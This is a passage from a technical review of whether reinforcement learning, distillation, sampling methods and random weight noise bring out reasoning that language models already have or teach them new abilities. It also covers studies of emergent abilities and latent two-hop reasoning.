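If RL had taught new methods, the trained models should have solved problems that the base models never solved, no matter how many attempts they made. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at selecting reasoning it can already do, and that it reduces the range of problems the model can solve. The range shrinks partly because the trained model's answers vary less, but raising its sampling temperature to make its output as random as the base model's didn't eliminate the difference.

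Their other argument is that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, and found that the RL-trained model's solutions were among the most predictable texts for the base model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only two AIME problems with 16 solutions each, and because perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a few decisive tokens hardly affect it. If a base model gives 96% of the tokens a probability of 1 and the other 4% a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is about 1.1, close to the minimum of 1, even though those few tokens could be what makes the solution work.

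### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer at large k may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%, and a model that guesses sensibly should do better. Base models also give more varied answers than RL-trained ones, so they have more chances to hit the right number by accident. This alone could explain some of their catching up at large k.

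Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the correct solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained model also had 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On AIME, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, especially for AIME, where guessing is the greater worry.

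Programming gives better evidence than mathematics, because a guessed program almost never passes a set of tests. The curves for code had the same shape as those for mathematics, so lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation.

### Why RL has trouble with problems out of reach

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, helps to explain this pattern. For each problem, it samples a group of attempts and scores each one relative to the others. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens when every attempt fails. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its weight in training is

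$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all the attempts are wrong, every $r_i$ equals the average, every weight is zero, and the reward teaches the model nothing about that problem.

Reinforcement learning (RL) that compares a group of attempts at the same problem gets a useful signal only when some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts per problem, this happens about 15% of the time if the model's success rate is 2%, and less than 1% of the time if it is 0.1%. RL therefore works mostly on problems the model can already solve sometimes. These odds apply to each problem separately, though. A model could still get better at a hard problem by practising easier ones that use the same methods, so the algorithm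 doesn't rule out new abilities.

### Sampling from sharpened probabilities

If RL only makes a model's likely solutions likelier, the same should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which draws answers in proportion to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives an answer. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 makes likely answers likelier, and Karan and Du used 4.

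This differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, and two of the answers start with the same word. The last three columns give the chance of each answer under each method, using invented numbers.

| Answer | Opening word | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
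| X | "Since" | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| Y | "Let" | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| Z | "Let" | 30% | 42% | 19% |

X is the most likely answer, but it doesn't start with "Let", which is the more likely opening word at 60%. Low-temperature sampling chooses the opening word without regard to what follows, so it favours "Let" and usually misses X. Power sampling compares whole answers, but calculating the chances exactly would require the probability of every answer the model could write, and there are far too many.

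Karan and Du therefore use an approximate method from statistics, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the old text $x$ or the new text $x'$. It accepts the new text with probability

$$A = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

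where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance that rewriting $x$ produces $x'$. The $q$ terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. The software makes ten such attempts and then adds the next block. No program checks the answers, and the weights don't change, but the model generates about nine times as many tokens as usual.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with a copy that the researchers trained by GRPO on mathematics problems:

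| Method | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling closed 86% of the gap on MATH-500 and beat GRPO on programming, although the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Since the method adds no information from outside, the base model must already have been able to write these solutions. But low-temperature sampling, which costs nothing extra, closed 54% of the gap by itself. A good part of the apparent effect of RL on this test is that the model answers less randomly. (The paper gives exactly the same starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA for the mathematical version of this model, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.)

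Power sampling improves accuracy much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base and on Qwen3-4B-Base, which is below the 7B to 180B range. On MATH-500, it raised the 4B model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5% and the 8B model's from 76.0% to 78.5%. These gains are small partly because the baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already removes much of the randomness.

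On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain over greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The 8B model scored 20.0% on the 2024 problems and 23.3% on the 2025 problems with greedy decoding, and 16.7% and 20.4% with power sampling. The RL-trained 8B model scored 26.7% and 26.3%. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses got stuck repeating themselves. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that favors likely text may well produce it, especially in long solutions.

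### A single vector and a single word

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) also trained a very small addition to the model, as Morris and colleagues did with their 13 parameters. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, they trained steering vectors by RL and left the original weights unchanged. The same group had earlier found that one vector per layer could match full fine-tuning. In the new study, they trained one vector at one layer at a time, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and averaged the scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

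A vector at Qwen's last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. Because no layers follow it, this vector can affect how the model works through a problem only by changing which tokens it writes. It mainly raised the chance that the reply would start with "To". Just putting "To" at the start of the base model's reply raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. A reply that starts with "To" presumably goes on to set out a method (as in "To find the area, we..."). In the Llama model, the last-layer vector did much less, and the opening it promoted most was "Step".

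Vectors at most other layers also helped, and the researchers studied the one at the next-to-last layer in detail. In Qwen, that vector made the model more likely to write words such as "calculations" where it would have written "solution", which may keep it from finishing too early. No single vector matched the full set when the models sampled their answers, but several individual vectors did under greedy decoding, so the full set may help partly by reducing randomness.

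The vectors partly carried over between related models. Those trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the Qwen2.5-7B base model 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But they made that model's instruction-tuned version worse, so they don't improve reasoning in every model.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of the gain from RL depends on particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then ran the base and trained models side by side and compared each model's most likely next token at every step. When the two tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model as usual, and when they differed, they used the trained model's token.

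The software took the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions, and this recovered 90.5% of the gain. The researchers also tried simpler interventions on the base model:

| What the researchers did to Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@1 on AIME | Share of RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% | 0% |
| Forced the reply to start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Forced "Alright", then used the base model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.74% | 51% |
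| Used the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Forced "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule | 4.48% | below zero |
| Full RL training | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model starts nearly every reply with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training, but forcing "Alright, I" gave a lower score of 11.61%. The base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, so the effect of the opening is probably real but its size is uncertain.

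Most of the gain came from later choices, which were hard to imitate. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per response and the base model hardly ever does, but forcing the base model to write it by rule cut its accuracy by more than half. In the successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The rest were mostly formatting, and pauses such as "Wait" were rare. The trained model seems to have learned where a pause or a change of direction is useful.

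The 4B and 8B models behaved similarly. These are the 8B results on the same 120 problems:

| Qwen3-8B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.77% | 38.64% | 68.33% |
| RL-trained model | 28.32% | 50.10% | 66.82% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 27.16% | 51.69% | 72.50% |

Borrowing tokens recovered about 86% of the 8B model's gain at pass@1. The base model caught up with the RL-trained model at k = 256, as in the earlier study by Yue and colleagues, but the combination did better than either, perhaps because it kept some of the base model's variety. The researchers didn't test the "Alright" opening on the 8B model.

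The experiment behind the 90.5% figure shows that the gain depends on a small share of the tokens, but it can't show that the base model would have chosen those tokens by itself. A response with borrowed tokens was about 6,200 tokens long, so the 4% that were borrowed came to roughly 250 tokens. The trained model chose each of them after reading the problem and everything written so far. That is a lot of help, and it is tailored to each problem, unlike a 545-byte program that is used for a whole test.

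### Steering by category

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) restricted the help given to the base model much more tightly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built a hybrid in which a trained reasoning model selects the kind of step that comes next and the base model writes the words.

To identify the kinds of reasoning step, the researchers collected reasoning texts from the trained model and averaged its hidden states over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, and a language model read examples from each category and named it. Typical steps are checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal and going back to try another approach.

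For each category, the researchers trained a steering vector for the base model. They gave the base model text that the trained model had written and found the places where the two predicted different next tokens. At those places, they adjusted the vector until adding it to the base model's hidden states made the base model predict the trained model's token. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply the vector.

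The hybrid then works through a new problem one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder reads the trained model's hidden state and picks the most active category.
3. The software adds that category's vector to the base model's hidden state, and the base model writes the token.

The trained model controls only when to steer the base model, which of at most 15 vectors to use, and how strongly. It never supplies a word directly. Choosing among 15 vectors takes about 4 bits, compared with up to about 18 bits for choosing freely from a large vocabulary. But the trained model runs at every step, so the base model isn't reasoning alone.

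The researchers tried this with nine pairs of models from 0.5B to 32B parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. For the four pairs in which the trained model had learned by RL, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the gap between base and trained model. Without the two smallest models, that average is about 65%. For the five pairs in which the trained model had learned by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written solutions, the hybrid recovered an average of about 11%. That average falls to about 8% without QwQ-32B, which was trained by both methods.

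The fairest comparison uses three trained models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar scores on MATH-500:

| Trained model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Trained model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

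Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already had, while distillation gives it new ones. Their control experiments support the claim about RL, and show that the vectors and the choice of category both matter. In the 1.5B and 32B models, recovery fell from 77% to between 20% and 28% when the software chose the category at random, and below zero when it used random vectors of the same length.

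The conclusion about distillation is less secure because it rests on a failure to find suitable vectors, and the researchers acknowledge that better training might recover more. A distilled model also picks up its teacher's style, and a handful of vectors may not reproduce a very different style even if the base model could do the mathematics. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models than for the smaller ones, which fits the idea that larger base models already have more of the abilities the teacher demonstrates.

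### Training that seems to add something

Yue and colleagues also found that distillation extends what a model can do. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tried, whereas base models caught up with the RL-trained models as k grew. One would expect this if DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained methods that the base model rarely or never used.

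Cai and colleagues tried to get a similar result mostly through RL. They took five models of 7B and 8B parameters and gave each three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find those the model solved rarely or never. A stronger model wrote solutions for 20 to 43 of these problems. The researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on those solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems matched to its level. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

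The improvement can't be credited to RL alone, because every round also included a little distillation. The study compared the full recipe with ordinary RL but not with distillation alone. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The starting scores are also strangely low. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on MATH-500, where Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is already a reasoning model, got 15.2%. Something other than mathematical ability, such as a length limit or a problem with the answer format, may have lowered these scores, and training may have fixed part of that.

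In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the model can use a search tool. Some questions need two searches in order, such as one to identify a film's director and another to find the director's nationality. No number of single-search attempts will answer such a question. They therefore measured pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of searching each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 problems, either by RL or by imitating expert examples.

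On 100 two-step questions, with 64 attempts per question and five rounds of searching, the original model solved 77, the RL-trained model 81, and the model trained by imitation 73. With one attempt, the RL-trained model did slightly worse than the original (33.5% against 36.3%), but it pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that RL extended what the model could do.

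But the RL-trained model gained only five questions and lost one. Six tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three and lost three, so a few results can change even without relevant training. The researchers' explanation is that RL shifted the model towards search strategies that the original model already used sometimes. If so, the original model should be able to solve the new questions with enough attempts, which would put them within its boundary by the researchers' own definition.

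In their imitation experiment, the model trained on expert examples tried about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the original model. The questions it could no longer solve outnumbered those it newly solved. Distillation can evidently narrow what a model can do as well as extend it, depending on the examples and how many there are.

Longer training may also matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5B model, much smaller than those covered here, through RL on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on hidden states from every stage of training to track the same features throughout. Most of the early change was in features for formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. Adding these features to the original model's hidden states raised its accuracy under strict format rules from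 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after RL (17.5%). Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored.

When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they interpret as a real but modest gain in reasoning. All the reported rates are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the gain is 13 problems. They didn't check whether the earlier model could have solved those 13 with more attempts. They did check this on a related model, using 29 GSM8K problems that it failed under greedy decoding before RL but solved afterwards. The base version solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, it succeeded on 23.5% of attempts at these problems, so they were not very hard for it. Du and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 study reporting that prolonged RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

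### What would count as a new ability

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the boundary. Zhai and colleagues define it as the set of problems that a model would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes almost every problem, because a model gives every token some probability and will eventually write any correct solution by chance, unless the software rules out the least likely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice.

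A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. After 256 failures in a row, its success rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 64 failures it could be as high as 4.6%. If a model first solves a problem after training, its success rate may therefore have risen from 0.5% to 5%, which is the same kind of improvement as going from 5% to 50%.

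Better reliability at each step can also look like a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 7,500 attempts, and its pass@256 is about 3%. If training raises its reliability to 97% per step, it solves the problem 30% of the time and its pass@256 is practically 100%, even though it has learned no new kind of step. RL could increase the range of long problems a model can solve in this way even if Venhoff and colleagues are right that it mostly teaches a model when to use the abilities it already has.

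A convincing case that training created a new ability would need several kinds of evidence. Over thousands of attempts, the base model should succeed no more often than it would by guessing, and its occasional right answers should come with wrong reasoning. Light help, such as a better opening word, worked examples in the prompt or a steering vector, should make little difference. The trained model should solve new problems of the same type with valid reasoning, so that memorised answers can't explain its success. The cleanest test would use a method the researchers had invented, since they would know it wasn't in the base model's training data.

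Distilled models look like the best candidates, but none of these studies ran all the checks on one. Information measures, such as the length of the shortest added program, would help because they don't need a sharp boundary and would show how much of a new method the training had to supply.

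## Do larger models hold more unseen capability than smaller ones?

Larger models usually score higher, but their scores don't measure how much capability remains unseen. Training with more text and more parameters could give a model more capabilities that ordinary prompts never elicit, or it could make the model better at using the capabilities it has, so that less stays hidden. Researchers came close to this question in the debate over emergent abilities, which began in 2022.

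### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models do no better than chance on some tasks until they pass a certain scale, then improve abruptly. They called such abilities emergent. The claim worried people who plan for dangerous capabilities, because if a skill can appear without any earlier sign, they can't predict from tests of the current model whether the next one will have it.

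In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer. Suppose a multiplication problem has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. At 50% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time; at 70%, 17%; and at 90%, 59%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Counting the share of correct digits would have shown this improvement. On this account, the smaller models already had part of the skill, but the scoring didn't show it.

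Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found cases that the reply doesn't cover. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on CommonsenseQA, the jump remained when they scored the models by the probability of the right option. Each answer is a single letter, so there are no small errors to compound. They also note that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, since a program that is almost right, for example, usually doesn't run.

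### Fine-tuning small models to predict large ones

Snell and colleagues then tried to forecast the jump. They used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Llama, at 3B, 7B and 13B parameters, with copies saved at many points during training. They measured scale by pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, rather than by parameter count. The loss is given in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks, both before and after fine-tuning. In these experiments, extra parameters helped only by lowering the loss, and a small model trained for longer could match a larger one.

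They describe the score as a flat line that bends upwards at an elbow:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L, 0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $E$ the loss at which the ability appears, $B$ the score from guessing and $A$ the steepness of the rise afterwards. Fine-tuning on the task moved the elbow to weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. The following numbers are invented, with an elbow at a loss of 1.80 for models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and at 1.95 after fine-tuning.

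| Pretraining loss | Score with examples in the prompt | Score after fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1.90 | 25% | 30% | 5 |
| 1.80 | 25% | 40% | 15 |
| 1.70 | 35% | 50% | 15 |

If the gap between the two columns counts as unseen ability, it is zero in the weakest models, grows with scale until the ability starts to show without fine-tuning, and then stays constant. It stays constant partly because both columns use the same slope $A$, which is an assumption. The gap must eventually close, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the column without fine-tuning also reaches that limit. So even in this simple picture, larger models don't always have more unseen ability, and the unseen part of a skill is largest around the point where the skill is about to become visible.

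To predict that point, the researchers fitted a formula for how the elbow moves with the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

They then extrapolated the formula down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They fitted it on the 3B models alone, some of them fine-tuned on only a few hundred examples, and used the 7B and 13B models to check. On all four tasks, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true elbow. The forecasts worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. These multiples measure how far ahead the method can forecast, not the size of the shift itself, which depends on how many examples the model trains on.

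The GSM8K result is a little inconsistent. One forecast failed between two that succeeded, and three of the 3B copies were already slightly past the elbow even though they scored under 3%. Always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

The largest models in the study were Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, evaluated on APPS, a hard programming test. With ordinary prompting, the two smaller models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70B model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the elbow into the range of sizes tested. Without fine-tuning, the formula places the elbow at about 325B parameters, with a range of 250B to 500B. Nobody can check this estimate, because Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size.

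Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brought out something the small models already had or taught them something new. On MMLU, adding examples to the prompt or training a short prefix of artificial tokens barely moved the elbow, but LoRA of rank 1, the smallest version, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. For a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, rank 1 means training 5,760 numbers instead of 8.3 million. That is still far more than the few hundred bytes that were enough to bring out arithmetic in OLMo 3 32B. MMLU asks about facts from many subjects, and a model can't learn the answers to new questions from the ones it trained on. It could learn how to pick between options, which may be most of what the small models lacked.

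### Guessing new weights at random

Fine-tuning searches for better weights in a directed way. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) instead added random noise to every weight of a trained model and checked whether it did better on a task. This would be hopeless for an untrained network, but they found that it works surprisingly often for a large trained model, and more often the larger the model.

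They call the success rate solution density. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the score on a task and $\epsilon$ for the noise, the density at a margin $m$ is

$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right],$$

with each number in $\epsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005. They measured it on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. With 500 random changes per model, the share that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number, it rose from 8% to 60%. In their image, a good solution near a small model is a needle in a haystack, while a large model sits in a thicket of them.

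The rise from 0% to 64% could partly show that large models tolerate noise better, because a tie counts as a success at $m = 0$. A model that the noise didn't affect would score 100%, and one whose answers were only reshuffled, with about as many fixed as broken, would score around 50%. The noise was also equally strong for every size, and 0.005 may be too strong for a 0.5B model. The better evidence for a thicket is that the share of changes gaining at least five points also rose steadily with size.

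The second claim is that the improved models are specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 changed models on seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and computed

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - (\text{average correlation between the rankings on two tasks}).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ would be 0 if the same changed models ranked highest on every task, and 1 if a model's rank on one task were unrelated to its rank on another. It rose with model size, which the paper interprets as a growing variety of experts. But chance can also produce unrelated rankings. If the changes hardly altered a large model's skill, the changed models' ranks would mostly reflect luck on each test, and $\mathcal{D}$ would be close to 1. Ranking the same changed models on two separate halves of a test would distinguish expertise from luck, because an expert should do well on both halves.

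They also reproduced the pattern in a toy network that continues simple curves. Adding noise to an untrained network produced nothing useful. When they added noise to a network trained on many kinds of curve, some of the noisy copies continued a straight line well even though the original didn't. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them nearly perfectly, so noise didn't help. If language models behave the same way, their unseen capability depends on the variety of their training data as well as on their size.

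### Guess, select and vote

The practical method built on this, RandOpt, has no training steps in the usual sense:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise in its weights.
2. Test every copy on 200 example problems.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Give each new problem to all 50 and take the most common answer.

With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, where RandOpt raised the score from 10.8% to 63.6%, compared with 10.0% after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

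Gan and Isola ran the full method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the models' scores on two mathematics tests. The share of errors removed is the gain in score divided by the original error rate.

| Model | GSM8K | Errors removed | MATH-500 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.9 → 54.1 | 24% | 19.8 → 35.3 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8 → 76.4 | 43% | 43.2 → 59.7 | 29% |
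| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.8 → 87.1 | 36% | 58.6 → 68.7 | 24% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 82.9 → 89.5 | 39% | 60.6 → 73.7 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 → 86.7 | 34% | 47.0 → 59.5 | 24% |

The gain rises between 0.5B and 1.5B but shows no trend after that, so the density of good changes may keep rising up to 32B without a matching rise in usable gain. Gan and Isola similarly say that the relationships appear to saturate at large sizes, and that the gain shrinks as the original models get better. The table also mixes three families of models trained on different data, which makes any effect of size harder to see.

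Much of RandOpt's gain also came from formatting. When Qwen2.5 3B was graded on GSM8K with a strict answer checker, RandOpt fixed the format for 19.0% of the problems, where the answer was already right, and turned wrong answers into right ones for 12.3%.

Much of the gain comes from voting. On MATH-500, the original Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 43.2%, the best single copy 48.5%, and the vote of 50 copies 59.7%. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, used a guided search to look for better single copies of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 3B. They tested all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run on fresh problems. Among the best candidates, scores on the selection problems kept rising to 88%, while scores on two other sets of problems stayed flat at about 79% and 68%, so at the top of the ranking they were selecting for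 luck. The one exception was on Countdown with the 3B model, where one of ten runs found a single copy that scored 34.5% on new problems, against 15.5% for the original. They never found the region around that copy again.

### The same gains with frozen weights

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then showed that they don't need new weights. They first restricted the noise to one layer of OLMo 3 7B. On Countdown that recovered much of the gain, whichever layer they chose. They then left the weights alone altogether and added random numbers to the model's output scores:

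$$z' = z + \sigma\epsilon.$$

Each of the 1,000 variants got its own list of random numbers $\epsilon$, one per token in the vocabulary, and used the same list throughout all its answers. One variant might, for example, always slightly favour "so" over "therefore". The rest of the method was the same as before, with selection on 200 problems and a vote among the best 50 variants. The next table shows the results for OLMo 3 7B, in percent. The plain voting column uses 50 ordinary samples from the unchanged model, with no selection.

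| Test | Original | Noise in all weights | Plain voting | Noise in output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 73.2 |

The versions with noise in all weights used 1,000 copies, or 2,000 on Countdown. With 5,000 copies, noise in the weights reached 80.7% on MATH-500, so part of its deficit there came from using too few copies. Dufour and colleagues also ran a matched comparison with the original code, 5,000 variants each, on seven tasks and four models of 0.5B to 7B. Of the 28 combinations, noise in the output scores was significantly better on three, significantly worse on three, and statistically indistinguishable from noise in the weights on the other 22.

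They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, keeping the variants that do well, and voting. On a strong model, plain voting produces most of the gain. Selection matters more on weak models because voting doesn't help when most answers are wrong. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 24.9% on Countdown with plain voting and 40.4% with selected noise added to its output scores.

Other checks support the same conclusion. The 50 best copies for Countdown shared no detectable direction, so they didn't seem to come from one good region. The best single copy gained 11 points on the selection problems but only 2.4 on new ones. Averaging the weights of selected copies eliminated the gain on MATH-500 (62.0%, against 63.3% for the original).

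The chemistry test asks for the type of a reaction. Noise of either kind raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly what a program would score by giving the most common type every time. Readers could easily mistake this gain for skill at chemistry.

If anything, this makes the gains easier to interpret as latent capability. Random numbers added to a frozen model's output scores can't contain any mathematics, and selecting among them adds very little information. Specifying which 50 of 5,000 random variants to keep takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. So nearly all the ability behind the rise from 63.3% to 81.3% was already in the model. Its default answer, made by choosing the most likely token at each step, showed less of that ability than the spread of its answers did.

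What the rebuttal doesn't reach is the claim about size. Dufour and colleagues tested no language model above 7B, and they say that larger models might have structure in their weights that noise in the output scores can't imitate. They also didn't test Llama 3.1 8B, which had the most dramatic gain in the original study. And their argument for why the two kinds of noise should be equivalent holds only when the noise is small. They approximated the effect of a weight change by a straight line,

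$$z(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) \approx z(\theta) + \sigma J\epsilon,$$

where $J$ records how fast each output score changes with each weight. With noise of 0.001, this predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's choice of next token. At 0.004 it predicted 47%, and at 0.006 only 25%. Gan and Isola measured density with noise of 0.005, where the approximation mostly fails.

The figure of 64% at 32B stands, but it is unclear what it measures. The obvious experiment is to count how often random output scores match or beat the original at 32B, with a margin and on fresh problems. If that frequency also rises with size, larger models can probably give a wider variety of good answers, and experts hidden in nearby weights aren't needed to explain the result.

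### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Two-hop questions, which need one fact to find another, are a clearer example of a model holding knowledge it doesn't use. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder (the first hop) and then recall that his mother was called Lula (the second). A model that writes out its reasoning can do this one fact at a time, but a model that answers at once has to do both hops in a single pass through its layers.

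Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", translated it into vocabulary terms, and measured how strongly it pointed to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They compared this with the signal from a prompt about "Thriller". If the model is working out who the singer is, the signal should be stronger with "Superstition". By chance, it would be stronger half the time.

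For the second hop, they altered the hidden state to strengthen the signal for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50%.

The first hop appeared in about 70% of cases and the second in about 60%. Both appeared in about 40% of cases, which is above the 25% expected by chance but close to the 42% expected if the two hops occurred independently at those rates. Results varied widely between prompt types. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence was strong, with the expected effects in more than 80% of cases.

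As the models grew, the first hop became clearly more frequent, but the second hop and the two together stayed roughly constant. A 70B model works out the middle answer more often than a 7B model, but isn't noticeably better at using it. Larger models therefore held more unseen information, though not clearly more unseen ability. The method tracks only the first token of a name at one position, so Yang and colleagues think it may underestimate the reasoning. It also doesn't measure whether the model gave the right answer.

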